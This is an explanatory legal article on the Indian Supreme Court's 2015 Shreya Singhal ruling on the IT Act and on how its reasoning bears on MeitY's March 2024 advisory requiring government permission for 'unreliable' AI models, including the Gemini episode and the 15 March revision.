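# Shreya Singhal v. Union of India and the dispute over India's March 2024 AI advisory

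## What did the Supreme Court decide in Shreya Singhal?

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, decided on 24 March 2015, the Supreme Court of India struck down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or annoying messages online. The bench, Jasti Chelameswar and Rohinton F. Nariman, also upheld the government's power to block web content and narrowed the conditions under which a platform must remove what its users post.

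The ruling returned to public debate nine years later, over artificial intelligence. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which administers the IT Act, told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to the Indian public. Critics replied with arguments much like those of the 2015 petitioners, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the permission requirement. How much the ruling helps the critics depends on which part they rely on, because the Court treated the three main provisions before it very differently.

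### The right, the offence and the arrests

Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution gives citizens the right to freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict that right by law if the restriction is reasonable and falls under one of eight heads: India's sovereignty and integrity, its security, its good relations with other countries, public order, decency or morality, defamation, contempt of court, and incitement to an offence. The list is exhaustive, so a law that restricts speech only for the general good of the public is invalid, however sensible its aim. Jonathan McCully, in a case note for the media-law blog Inforrm, points out that human rights treaties also let states restrict speech to protect "the rights of others".

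Section 66A, which Parliament added to the IT Act in 2008, applied to anyone who used a computer or a communication device to send:

- information that was "grossly offensive" or had "menacing character";
- information the sender knew to be false, sent persistently to cause annoyance, inconvenience, danger, obstruction, insult, injury, criminal intimidation, enmity, hatred or ill will;
- email meant to annoy or inconvenience the recipient, or to mislead them about where it came from.

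The offence carried up to three years in prison and a fine, a sentence long enough for the police to arrest without a warrant. The Act did not define the terms that determined what counted as an offence.

Police repeatedly arrested people over online remarks. In 2012 police in Maharashtra arrested Shaheen Dhada, who had questioned on Facebook why Mumbai had shut down for the funeral of the politician Bal Thackeray, and Renu Srinivasan, who had "liked" the comment. Hariharan (2015), writing for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, lists others: Devu Chodankar in Goa and Syed Waqar in Karnataka, both arrested in 2014 over posts about Narendra Modi, and a man in Puducherry who had criticised the son of the politician P. Chidambaram. Human Rights Watch (2015) reports that a professor and a political cartoonist were also arrested. Most of the known cases concerned remarks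 about politicians, rather than the dangerous rumours that the government later described to the Court.

Shreya Singhal, a law student who had not been arrested herself, filed her petition in 2012 after the Maharashtra arrests. She argued that Section 66A was vague and deterred people from lawful speech. The Court heard her case together with challenges from a rights group, a member of parliament, an internet company and an industry association, some of which targeted the blocking power in Section 69A and the platform rules in Section 79. Legally India's *Everyone who uses the internet should care about the IT Act case* (2014) reported that the government told the judges in December 2014 that Parliament had written the provisions to deal with people who post objectionable material on social media and websites. The government also argued that Section 66A was necessary for public order because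 the internet's reach allowed doctored pictures and rumours to spread so fast.

### Why Section 66A fell

The Court began by distinguishing discussion, advocacy and incitement in paragraph 13. Discussing or advocating a cause, "howsoever unpopular", is at the heart of Article 19(1)(a). The state may use Article 19(2) to curtail discussion or advocacy only when it reaches the level of incitement. For example, someone who writes that a religious custom is cruel is discussing it, and someone who calls for its abolition is advocating. The state may not restrict either, but it may restrict speech that urges a crowd to burn down the temple tonight.

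Under Section 66A, sending an annoying message was the same offence whether it was part of a discussion, advocacy or incitement. To save the section, the government therefore had to tie it closely to a ground listed in Article 19(2), and it offered four.

Public order was the most serious of these grounds. The Court took the phrase to mean the tranquillity of the community at large, so it asked whether an act disturbs the life of the community or merely affects an individual. Section 66A made no such distinction, since it covered a message to one person as fully as a post to millions. A prosecutor also did not have to show that the message had any tendency to cause disorder, which the Court held should have been an element of the offence.

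The Court dealt with the other three grounds more briefly. Defamation requires injury to reputation, but a message can be grossly offensive or annoying without harming anyone's reputation. Incitement to an offence requires that someone be incited, and Section 66A had no such requirement. As for decency or morality, offensive material need not be obscene, and the section did not contain the word "obscene".

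The government then asked the judges to save the section by reading the Article 19(2) grounds into it. Indian courts can "read down" a provision, which means giving it a narrower meaning than its words suggest so that it stays valid. The judges refused, reasoning that Parliament would have written those limits into Section 66A if it had wanted them, and that adding them now would amount to replacing the whole section. They did read down Section 79 later in the judgment, apparently because it already had a workable structure and only one phrase needed narrowing, whereas Section 66A had no lawful core to narrow it to.

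#### Vagueness

A criminal law is vague when an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids and police and courts have no standard to apply. The Court found in paragraph 76 that every expression in Section 66A was nebulous. What offends or annoys one person may not bother another. Even "persistently" had no fixed meaning, and the judges asked whether it took three messages or eight.

Annoyance can be part of a valid offence, and the Court gave examples from the Indian Penal Code, then the main criminal statute. One section punished a drunk person who annoyed others in a public place. It specified the offender's condition and the place, so people knew what to avoid, whereas Section 66A specified only the medium.

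The Court also had some evidence from Britain, which has a similar offence, that the words could not be applied consistently. In *Chambers v DPP*, a man had joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport. One court thought him guilty of sending a menacing message, but a higher court acquitted him on the same facts. In *DPP v Collins*, judges disagreed over whether a man's messages were grossly offensive. The Court reasoned that if "judicially trained minds" could reach opposite conclusions on identical facts, there was no manageable standard. This is a good argument, but it would also apply to words such as "negligent" and "reasonable", which remain in the law even though appeal courts often reverse lower courts over them on identical facts. The argument has more force here because the words were undefined, the offence carried a prison sentence, and the law punished speech.

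#### Overbreadth

Overbreadth is a separate defect. A law is overbroad when it prohibits protected speech along with the speech it may forbid, even if its wording is clear. For example, a ban on all political posts would be clear but overbroad.

In paragraphs 83 to 90, the Court explained why Section 66A was too broad. It gave examples of opinions that parts of Indian society would find grossly offensive, such as support for the emancipation of women and for the abolition of the caste system. Section 66A covered both, and the Court wrote that it covered "virtually any opinion on any subject", since any serious opinion that dissents from the mores of the day will annoy somebody. Such a law has a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they fear punishment. The judges relied in part on *Kameshwar Prasad*, a 1962 decision about a ban on demonstrations by government servants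 in Bihar. A larger bench had struck down the whole ban because it did not distinguish peaceful demonstrations from disorderly ones.

The Additional Solicitor General also assured the Court, on the government's behalf, that Section 66A would be administered reasonably. In paragraph 92 the judges declined to rely on that assurance: "Governments may come and Governments may go but Section 66A goes on forever." The promise would not bind the next government, so the Court had to judge the section by its text. The judges also refused to cut out only the worst phrases. They struck down the whole section, along with Section 118(d) of the Kerala Police Act, a state law that similarly punished people for causing annoyance.

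#### Separate offences for the internet

The Court also held that Parliament may create offences that apply only to internet speech. The petitioners had argued that Section 66A violated the guarantee of equality in Article 14 because it punished online what was legal in print. The Court rejected that argument because anyone can publish online at almost no cost and a post can reach millions of people very quickly.

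The Additional Solicitor General asked the Court to apply a more relaxed standard of reasonableness to such laws because the internet differs from newspapers and broadcasting in several ways. The Court refused, saying in paragraph 28 that none of the listed differences justified it. A new offence specific to the internet must still be narrow and fall under one of the eight grounds.

### Why the blocking power survived

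Section 69A lets the central government order online information blocked from public access. On its face, this power is more drastic than Section 66A because it removes speech directly. If an intermediary disobeys an order, those responsible face up to seven years in prison. The Court upheld Section 69A and its 2009 procedural rules in paragraphs 109 to 111.

The Court gave two kinds of reasons. First, the grounds for blocking are narrow. The government must be satisfied that blocking is necessary, and it may block only to protect the sovereignty and integrity of India, defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states or public order, or to prevent incitement to certain serious offences connected with these. Annoyance is not a ground for blocking. Second, the Court looked at the procedure, which works roughly as follows.

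1. A ministry or other authorised body sends a request to a designated officer.
2. A committee examines the request. The person who posted the material, if the officer can identify them, or the intermediary that carries it gets at least 48 hours' notice and may reply.
3. If the committee finds blocking necessary and the head of the department approves, the officer issues the order. The government must record its reasons in writing.
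4. A separate review committee meets at least every two months and can set an order aside.

In an emergency the government may block material first, but it must bring the matter before the committee within 48 hours. The Court emphasized the recorded reasons because they allow a person to challenge the order before a High Court. It also read the rules as giving a hearing to the author of the material, if known, as well as to the platform.

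Hariharan thought the judges had been too easily satisfied, because the same rules keep blocking requests and orders confidential, so neither the author nor the readers may ever learn that an order exists or why. She also says that no judicial review is available for each order, which is hard to reconcile with paragraph 109. Her complaint about secrecy is stronger. A right to challenge written reasons is of little use to someone who never sees them, and the Court did not address the position of readers, although it had cared about them when it discussed Section 66A. WILMap's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India, No. 167/2012*, an entry in a Stanford database of platform law, says the Court required all blocking orders to be public, but the passages on Section 69A contain no such requirement.

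### What a platform must do about a complaint

Section 79 concerns intermediaries, which are services that receive, store or transmit electronic records on behalf of others, such as social networks, search engines and internet providers. A person defamed by a user's post might want to sue the service as well as the user. Section 79 gives the service a "safe harbour", an exemption from liability for other people's content.

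To qualify for the exemption, a service must not have initiated the transmission or chosen or altered its contents. It must also observe "due diligence", a set of duties that the government spells out in the IT Rules made under the Act (the Court considered the 2011 version). Under Section 79(3)(b), a service loses the exemption if it has "actual knowledge", or receives notice from the government, that someone is using material on its system to commit an unlawful act, and then fails to remove the material quickly. Losing safe harbour is not itself a penalty, but it exposes the service to whatever liability other laws impose for the content.

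The problem was that, under Rule 3(4) of the 2011 Rules, an ordinary complaint from an affected person could give an intermediary "actual knowledge". Suppose a tenant writes on a social network that a named builder used substandard concrete, and the builder emails the network calling the claim a defamatory lie. Before the ruling, the network had 36 hours to act on the email and no means of testing the concrete. It could be liable along with the tenant if it left the post up and a court later found the post defamatory, but it would probably suffer nothing for removing a true and useful post. Hariharan cites earlier studies that found intermediaries in this position removed too much.

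After the ruling, the builder's email no longer has that effect. The network may still remove the post under its own terms of use, but it keeps its safe harbour if it does nothing. The builder has to go to court, where a judge decides whether the post is unlawful. The network risks losing its safe harbour only if it knows that a court has ordered removal and fails to comply promptly. The Court reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and cannot be expected to judge which are legitimate.

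The ruling is less clear about complaints from the government, because the Court described its holding in three places and used different words each time.

- Paragraph 117, on Section 79(3)(b): the intermediary must have "actual knowledge that a court order has been passed".
- Paragraph 118, on Rule 3(4): knowledge "must only be through the medium of a court order".
- Paragraph 119(c), in the summary of conclusions: knowledge comes "from a court order or on being notified by the appropriate government".

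Read alone, paragraph 118 implies that only a court can trigger the duty to remove, but the summary implies that a ministry can too. Commentators split in much the same way. SFLC.in's *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a short case summary from an Indian digital-rights group, mentions a court order or a government notification, as do Hariharan and McCully. According to the WILMap entry, removal requires an order from an "adjudicatory body".

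The wording of the statute explains most of the difference. Section 79(3)(b) has two triggers joined by "or": actual knowledge, and notice from the government. The Court confined actual knowledge to knowledge of a court order but left the second trigger unchanged. Paragraph 117 goes on to require that "the Court order and/or the notification" keep strictly to the subjects in Article 19(2), which would be strange if notifications no longer counted. Rule 3(4) dealt with the platform's own knowledge and complaints from affected persons, and did not mention government notices. Once the Court had ruled out private complaints, a court order was the only trigger left for paragraph 118 to name. On this reading, paragraph 119(c) is the most complete of the three statements, and a government notice does count.

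The Court limited the subjects on which the government may send a notice under Section 79(3)(b), but it did not decide which officials may send one, whether they must give reasons, or whether the author of the post gets a hearing. A few paragraphs earlier, it had upheld Section 69A because of these safeguards. If a notice needs none of them, an official can get by letter much of what Section 69A allows only after a committee has met. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials use Section 79(3)(b) to make Meta and X take down posts, with little transparency, and litigants have asked later courts to say what the 2015 holding permits.

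### Prosecutions after the ruling

Police kept using Section 66A for years after the judgment. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that in March 2016 officers in Madhya Pradesh arrested a man under it for a comment about the head of the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation. In *Sec. 66A and Other Legal Zombies* (2018), the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, found the section still in use across India and blamed poor communication within and between government institutions. In February 2019 the Supreme Court ordered that copies of the judgment be sent to courts, state governments and police chiefs; Apar (2019), in *To stab or not to stab*, found that most courts had complied. ThePrint reported on a petition by the People's Union for Civil Liberties that used online court records to count 1,307 cases registered in eleven states after the ruling. In July 2021 the Home Ministry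 told police to register no new cases and to withdraw pending ones, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *Dead and Alive*. Lokmat Times reported that the government's own report to the Court, based on data from some of the states, still showed more than 900 cases registered since the judgment. On 12 October 2022, in *Peoples Union for Civil Liberties versus Union of India*, the Supreme Court held that such proceedings were "directly in the teeth" of its 2015 ruling. It declared that no citizen can be prosecuted under Section 66A, deleted the section from all pending cases while letting any other charges continue, and directed police chiefs and home secretaries to have their forces register no more cases under it. It also required any publication that quotes Section 66A to tell readers that the Court has found it unconstitutional. Parliament removed the section from the IT Act with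 effect from 30 November 2023, according to a memorandum with MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023).

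## What did the March 2024 advisory require, and what did the revision change?

On 7 November 2023, three weeks before the repeal of Section 66A took effect, MeitY issued its first advisory to platforms about AI. An advisory is a letter telling companies how the ministry expects them to follow existing law. This one covered deepfakes, which are images and recordings made or altered with AI that pass for real. According to Nagaland Tribune's *Centre issues advisory to social media companies to identify misinformation and deepfakes* (2023), the ministry told the large social media companies to remove such material within 36 hours of a report from a user or the government. A user's report was enough to start the 36-hour period, although the Supreme Court had held in 2015 that a private complaint does not give a platform "actual knowledge".

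A second deepfake advisory, for all intermediaries, relied on Rule 3(1)(b) of the 2021 IT Rules, which lists eleven types of content that platforms must keep off their services, including misinformation and impersonation. According to MeitY's written answer to Parliament, *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024), platforms had to remind users of the prohibited content at every login, tell them about the criminal penalties, remove deepfakes that impersonate people, and keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. MeitY also warned that platforms failing to comply would automatically lose their safe harbour.

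The correct date of this advisory is 26 December 2023. MeitY gave that date in the same answer to Parliament and again a week later in *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024). Some accounts, including the law firm JSA's note *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), wrongly date it to 23 December.

### Gemini's answer about Modi

In February 2024 the journalist Arnab Ray posted screenshots of Gemini, Google's chatbot, answering the question "Is Modi a fascist?" Gemini replied that the prime minister had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Ray also showed that the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky had not produced similar answers, according to Mukherji's *Google AI's answer on whether Modi is 'fascist' sparks outrage in India*. Modi's followers accused Google of bias.

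Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state (a junior minister) at MeitY, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it violated both the intermediary rules and India's criminal law, according to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics.

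This defence made things worse. On 24 February Chandrasekhar wrote on X that saying "Sorry Unreliable" does not exempt a company from the law and that India's "Digital Nagriks" (digital citizens) were not to be experimented on (Daily Excelsior, *Digital nagriks not to be experimented on with 'unreliable' models*). Six days later, the ministry made "unreliable" one of its two tests for whether an AI model needed government permission.

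### The advisory of 1 March

The ministry addressed the first AI advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), to "all intermediaries / platforms". In practice it wrote to eight services, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). Six were social networks and messaging apps: Facebook, WhatsApp, Instagram, ShareChat, Snap and Twitter. The other two were Google (with YouTube), because of Gemini, and Microsoft (with LinkedIn), because of OpenAI. Lawyers at Khaitan & Co. noted on 12 March that the advisory was still not on the ministry's website, according to DataGuidance's *India* (2024), so other companies presumably learned of their new duties from the press.

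The permission clause covered "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software and algorithms. It required "explicit permission of the Government of India" to use them or make them available to users on the "Indian Internet". The wording also covered services that were already running, though news reports described it as a rule about launching new models. Read literally, it could have covered an online shop testing a new search algorithm on some of its customers.

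The ministry did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable", or say which official would decide, what an applicant had to submit, or how long a decision would take. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, points out that India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory that a developer could use to show its model was reliable. Even the most widely used models make errors, so a cautious company would have had to assume the clause applied to it.

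Besides getting permission, a company had to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the model's output before releasing the model. The ministry suggested but did not require a "consent popup" to tell users about this.

The remaining duties applied to platforms more generally:

- **Unlawful content.** Platforms had to ensure that AI on their services did not let users post or share anything unlawful under Rule 3(1)(b), or otherwise violate the IT Act.
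- **Bias and elections.** They had to ensure that their systems did not "permit any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of the electoral process.
- **Warnings to users.** Their terms of service had to explain what could happen to people who dealt in unlawful information, from removal of the material to loss of the account and punishment under the law.
- **Synthetic content.** If a service let people create or modify text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, it had to attach a label or permanent metadata (identifying data embedded in the file).
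- **Status report.** They had to comply immediately and report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

The ministry wanted the label or metadata on synthetic content to show that the content came from the service's tools, or to identify the user, the service and the "creator or first originator". The IT Rules already required large social media companies to help trace the first originator of a message, but only in serious matters such as national security, public order and sexual abuse. The advisory had no such limit and covered anything that might "potentially" mislead, which could include a parody. Tripathy adds that tracing originators had already caused technical difficulties for WhatsApp.

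The ministry named the IT Act and the 2021 IT Rules in the advisory's title, but the only provision it cited in the text was Rule 3(1)(b), which concerns prohibited content. It cited no provision that empowers it to license AI models, and this omission became central to the legal criticism. The ministry warned intermediaries, platforms and users that breaking the IT Act or the IT Rules could lead to prosecution under the Act and other criminal laws, but it did not specify a penalty for releasing a model without permission.

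### The founders' reaction and the ministers' replies

Chandrasekhar himself linked the advisory to Gemini when he explained it the next day. ThePrint quotes him as saying that the Gemini episode was "very embarrassing", and that calling a platform unreliable was no excuse to escape prosecution. He also advised platforms to tell consumers when a system was still under trial and get their consent. This was much milder than requiring government permission, and close to what the ministry settled for two weeks later.

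Start-up founders and investors objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", the media-law site IPRMENTLAW reports. CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public* names the investor Martin Casado among the critics. According to the Internet Governance Project, others warned of a "license-raj", the popular name for the system of permits that Indian businesses needed for decades after independence. They worried that small companies would have to wait for official approval before each release, while their competitors abroad would not. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen reports another suspicion, that the government wanted more control before the general election due that spring.

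Chandrasekhar replied on 4 March in two posts on X. In one, he said that the advisory was aimed at untested AI platforms and that the permission requirement applied only to "large platforms" and would "not apply to startups". In the other, he said the process would help shield companies from liability.

The exemption for start-ups met the founders' main complaint, but the minister announced it only on social media and did not say how to tell a start-up from a large platform. The advisory itself made no distinction by size. The Internet Governance Project also doubted that size was the right test. Krutrim, a new Indian rival to ChatGPT, had recently given users answers full of errors and made-up information, yet it drew far less attention than Gemini.

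His claim about liability is harder to accept. In the advisory, the ministry promised no immunity to companies that obtained permission, and it warned of prosecution. Labels and consent might help a company show that it had been careful if a user sued, but the company could adopt both without asking the government.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister in charge of MeitY, gave a third version on the same day. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) reports that he said the advisory was not binding and applied only to "significant social media intermediaries", a category in the IT Rules for social networks with more than five million registered users in India. The advisory as written apparently covered Perplexity, for example, since the IT Act counts search engines as intermediaries. Perplexity may have been exempt as a start-up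 under Chandrasekhar's version, and Vaishnaw's version did not cover it because it does not run a social network.

### The revision of 15 March

On 15 March, the ministry sent the same eight services a new advisory that replaced the first March advisory and left the December one in place.

| Duty | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Required for "under-testing" or "unreliable" models | Removed |
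| Label on fallible output | Required as well as permission | Kept; such models may be released once labelled |
| Consent pop-up | Suggested | Kept, with equivalent mechanisms also allowed |
| Unlawful content | Covers Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Kept, and extended to all other laws in force |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Kept without real change |
| Warnings to users | Required in terms of service | Kept |
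| Labels or metadata on synthetic content | Show that the content is synthetic, or identify the user and first originator | Kept, with new wording on identifying whoever alters the content |
| Status report | Due within 15 days | Removed |
| Time to comply | Immediately | Immediately |

Under the first advisory, a company with an unfinished Hindi chatbot had to apply for government permission, wait for an answer and then label the product before releasing it. The revision allowed the company to release the chatbot immediately, with a notice that its answers might be wrong.

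Although the ministry softened some requirements, it widened the duty on unlawful content. Platforms now had to consider every Indian law, not only the IT Act and its rules. IPRMENTLAW asks whether a platform would be in breach merely because a user typed an unlawful prompt, since no company can fully control what users type.

The revision also kept the duty on bias, the one that best fits the government's complaint about Gemini. Neither advisory defined bias. Tripathy doubts that anyone could comply fully, since bias can enter a model at any stage and some of it appears only in use. Many Indian languages give nouns a gender, so a model may produce gendered text where the user expected neutral text. The election clause has the same difficulty, and IPRMENTLAW raises the possibility that a plain fact about a political leader could count as a threat to the electoral process.

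Accounts of the metadata clause disagree. JSA reads the revision as keeping the duty to identify the first originator and adding one to identify any user or computer that later changes the content. AZB & Partners and IPRMENTLAW mention the person who makes the change but not the first originator. On either reading, the revision may be stricter in requiring identification as well as labelling. The first advisory joined these demands with "or", so a service could arguably comply by labelling content as synthetic without identifying anyone. IPRMENTLAW and datenschutz notizen describe identifying the person who alters the content as a further requirement, but AZB & Partners treat it as an alternative.

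Two other reported changes did not happen. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that the second advisory extended the consequences of non-compliance to intermediaries, platforms and users, but the ministry had already threatened all three on 1 March. JSA says that the revision extended the duties from large intermediaries to all intermediaries, but the first advisory had also addressed all of them. The limit to large platforms came from ministers' statements, and neither advisory included it.

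### Why the ministry retreated

The reasons for the retreat are poorly documented. AZB & Partners write that it was "presumably" due to industry concerns, Tripathy credits public debate, and JSA points to ambiguities in the first text. None quotes an explanation from the ministry or attributes the change to *Shreya Singhal*. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the episode as evidence that the government is agile, which is a generous reading given that the government withdrew the rule after two weeks.

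Pressure from industry is still the most likely cause. The founders complained first, the ministers narrowed the permission requirement within three days, and the ministry then removed it just before the status reports were due. The critics' legal arguments may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

The ministry continued to rely on the provisions that remained. It cited its advisories of 26 December and 15 March in a later advisory on the slow removal of illegal content, according to Mondaq's *New MeitY Advisory Seeks Prompt Removal of Prohibited Content from Platforms*.

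## Does the 2015 ruling count against the advisory?

Nobody seems to have cited *Shreya Singhal* by name against the first advisory, although several critics made arguments that the case would have supported. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, complained that the ministry had left the advisory's key terms undefined and cited no legal power to require permission. In The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information*, the advocates Ravi Singh Chhikara and Vaishali Chauhan made similar points and added that the government could use its permission to favour models whose output suited it.

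The omission is most surprising from the digital-rights groups that had followed the case for years. Arjun Adrian D'Souza, legal counsel at the Software Freedom Law Center according to IAPP's *India expands AI regulatory efforts*, criticised the advisory's undefined terms in his article for IAPP without mentioning the ruling. Prateek Waghre, then head of the Internet Freedom Foundation, called parts of the underlying IT Rules vague and wide in Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, but he didn't mention the ruling either. Meghna Bal, director of the Esya Centre, a technology-policy think tank, returned to the advisory in ThePrint's *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*. She listed the limits in Article 19(2) and called the advisory a licensing regime (misdating it to 2023), but did not name the case.

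Critics did cite the 2015 ruling later, against other measures. LiveLaw's *Balancing Urgency And Liberty* relies on it against rules on AI-generated content. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) and Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* cite it in criticising proposed amendments to the IT Rules. In March 2024 critics probably had a simpler objection, that the ministry had no power to demand permission. If that was right, it hardly mattered whether the demand was also vague. The permission rule also lasted only two weeks, which left little time to draft a petition.

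So the case against the advisory has to be built from arguments that nobody tied to the ruling at the time. Gemini's answer about Modi is a good test of them. According to the Reuters Institute, the answer also attributed the accusations of fascism to the Hindu nationalist ideology of Modi's party, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities. The test here is a hypothetical case in which Google had not yet released Gemini in India and the ministry had to decide whether to allow it.

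### Undefined terms

The complaint about the advisory's wording comes closest to the 2015 judgment. The Court struck down Section 66A partly because people could not tell what it prohibited and officials had no standard for applying it. "Under-testing" and "unreliable" have the same defect. Sinha notes that no law defines them and they have no accepted meaning in the scientific literature. Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory*, a submission intended for the ministry, collects objections from developers, founders and lawyers. They found even the labelling duty vague, because the ministry had not explained how to measure the "fallibility" that a label had to disclose.

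Google had already admitted that Gemini might not be reliable on politics, so Gemini arguably needed permission. It is harder to say whether the answer about Modi was unreliable. The answer described an accusation, and The Wire, an Indian news site, calls the answer a statement of fact. Google could not have known whether "unreliable" meant false, badly sourced, inconsistent with the answers about other leaders, or just offensive to the government.

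The government can reasonably reply that Section 66A was a crime with a three-year sentence, whereas the advisory created no crime. The Court treated vagueness as a defect in criminal laws. ThePrint reported that MeitY had warned that non-compliance "would result in penal consequences", but a ministry cannot create an offence by letter. Parliament had not made it a crime to release a chatbot without permission, so prosecutors could have charged Google only with breaking some other law.

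This reply does not answer half of the Court's reasoning, which was that vague words also leave officials free to decide as they please. That danger is greater under a permission rule than under Section 66A, because a prosecutor eventually had to persuade a judge that a message was grossly offensive, whereas an official could have left Google's application unanswered. Chhikara and Chauhan warn of favouritism and corruption for this reason. They also call the advisory arbitrary, which may be the better legal label, since Indian courts can strike down arbitrary official action under Article 14 whether or not it creates an offence. The 2015 ruling would then be a helpful analogy but would not settle the matter.

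A similar point applies to breadth. The Court objected to Section 66A in 2015 because it covered protected opinions. Bal observes that the permission clause covered even the customer-service bots on food-delivery apps, but few people would call a bot's message about a late delivery a protected opinion.

### A restriction without a law

Article 19(2) allows the state to restrict speech only by "law", and the ministry cited no law that let it require permission. The Wire reports that on 4 March the lawyer Apar Gupta asked Chandrasekhar on X which statute or legal power he was relying on. Tripathy thinks the clause is arguably an overreach, because nothing in the IT Act empowers the ministry to license AI.

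*Shreya Singhal* adds little to this argument, since everyone agreed in 2015 that Section 66A was a law. *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986) is more useful. In that case, a school had expelled three Jehovah's Witness children for refusing to sing the national anthem. The Supreme Court held that the education department's circulars had no statutory basis, so the state could not use them to restrict freedom of expression.

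According to JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), the ministers Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar both said that the advisory was not binding and only encouraged companies to comply voluntarily, to avoid being sued by consumers. On their account, a court had nothing to strike down, and Google could have released Gemini without asking permission.

This is hard to reconcile with a letter that demanded "explicit permission". CeRAI, a research centre on responsible AI at IIT Madras, thought the first advisory timely but complained that even the revised version, which the ministry presented as non-binding, sought immediate compliance and warned of prosecution.

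Companies also tend to obey such letters whether or not they have to. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India’s IT Rules*, agree that advisories are not binding, but they expect platforms to follow them because resisting puts safe harbour at risk. They add that neither side gains much from a court case, since the government might lose its rules and a platform that argues it is not an intermediary might lose its protection.

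Google's behaviour loosely fits this account. A few weeks after the Gemini episode, it limited the election questions that Gemini would answer in India "out of an abundance of caution", Reuters Institute reports. Google did not give the advisory as its reason. But a voter asking about a candidate might now get no answer, even though no official had refused permission and no judge had found anything unlawful. The Court held the same chilling effect against Section 66A.

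### The minister's assurances

Chandrasekhar tried to narrow the advisory by announcing on X that it did not apply to start-ups. The Court had refused to rely on a similar assurance about Section 66A because it would not bind the next government.

The ministry's 2024 assurance compares poorly with the one a senior law officer gave in open court in 2015. Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, gave it on social media. It contradicted the text of the advisory, and his cabinet minister described the scope differently on the same day. Hasgeek's contributors could not tell whether the posts were legally binding. Tripathy says the posts had no statutory effect and advises all intermediaries to heed the revised advisory, including those outside the group the minister had named. Chandrasekhar was also standing in the general election at the time. He lost in June and left the government, which illustrates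 the Court's point that an assurance does not bind successors.

One difference between the two cases is that only Parliament could rewrite Section 66A, whereas the ministry could narrow its own advisory with another letter. A formal correction would have been enough, and the ministry issued one on 15 March. But if a minister can change the rule with a post on X, it is hard to believe that the rule was ever a sound legal basis for refusing anyone permission.

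Lawyers also questioned Chandrasekhar's claim that the process was an "insurance policy" against consumers' lawsuits. Mishi Choudhary, a lawyer quoted in The Wire, asked how the government could insure anyone against a private lawsuit. Sinha asked which provision allowed the ministry to offer such protection, and why start-ups should be denied it if it was worth having.

### Permission before release

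A rule that requires official approval before publication is a prior restraint. Lawyers usually regard it as worse than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the official has stopped. If the ministry had refused to allow Gemini, Indian users would have lost the answer about Modi and everything else Gemini could have produced, such as recipes, translations and code. Without a permission rule, a politician who objected to the answer could have gone to court, and a judge would have examined that one answer.

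The Court did not rule on licensing in *Shreya Singhal*, but it upheld the blocking power in Section 69A because of safeguards such as the committee and the written reasons, and these are a useful standard for judging the advisory. The ministry offered none of them to applicants for permission. If the government needs such safeguards to block a single page that people can already read, it should need at least as many to keep a whole chatbot from the public. This comparison helps the critics more than anything the Court said about Section 66A, because it holds even if the advisory did not create a crime.

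The government can answer that it was licensing a product. Chandrasekhar, quoted in The Wire, compared AI with cars and microprocessors, which do not go straight from the laboratory to the public. The comparison is fair for software that controls a car's brakes, but a chatbot produces sentences, so an official assessing its reliability has to judge what it says. The ministry's interest in reliability began with a chatbot's answer about the prime minister.

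Whether a model's output counts as protected speech is unsettled. In *Pushing the limits of free speech in the age of Grok*, Divan finds it debatable that AI-generated expression should get the same protection as human speech. But she is writing about people using Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent, where the victims' privacy and dignity weigh heavily against the speaker. A model's answer about a prime minister's policies is much closer to the centre of free speech.

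Divan also notes that Indian courts have tolerated prior restraint. In *K.A. Abbas v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court accepted the censorship of films before release because films stir the emotions more deeply than other art. The government could argue that a machine that talks with millions of people has at least as strong an effect. But film censors work under an Act of Parliament, and the ministry had no equivalent statute for AI. The Court's 2015 reasoning on internet offences, which Divan also cites, would let Parliament write special rules for AI but would not lower the standard those rules must meet.

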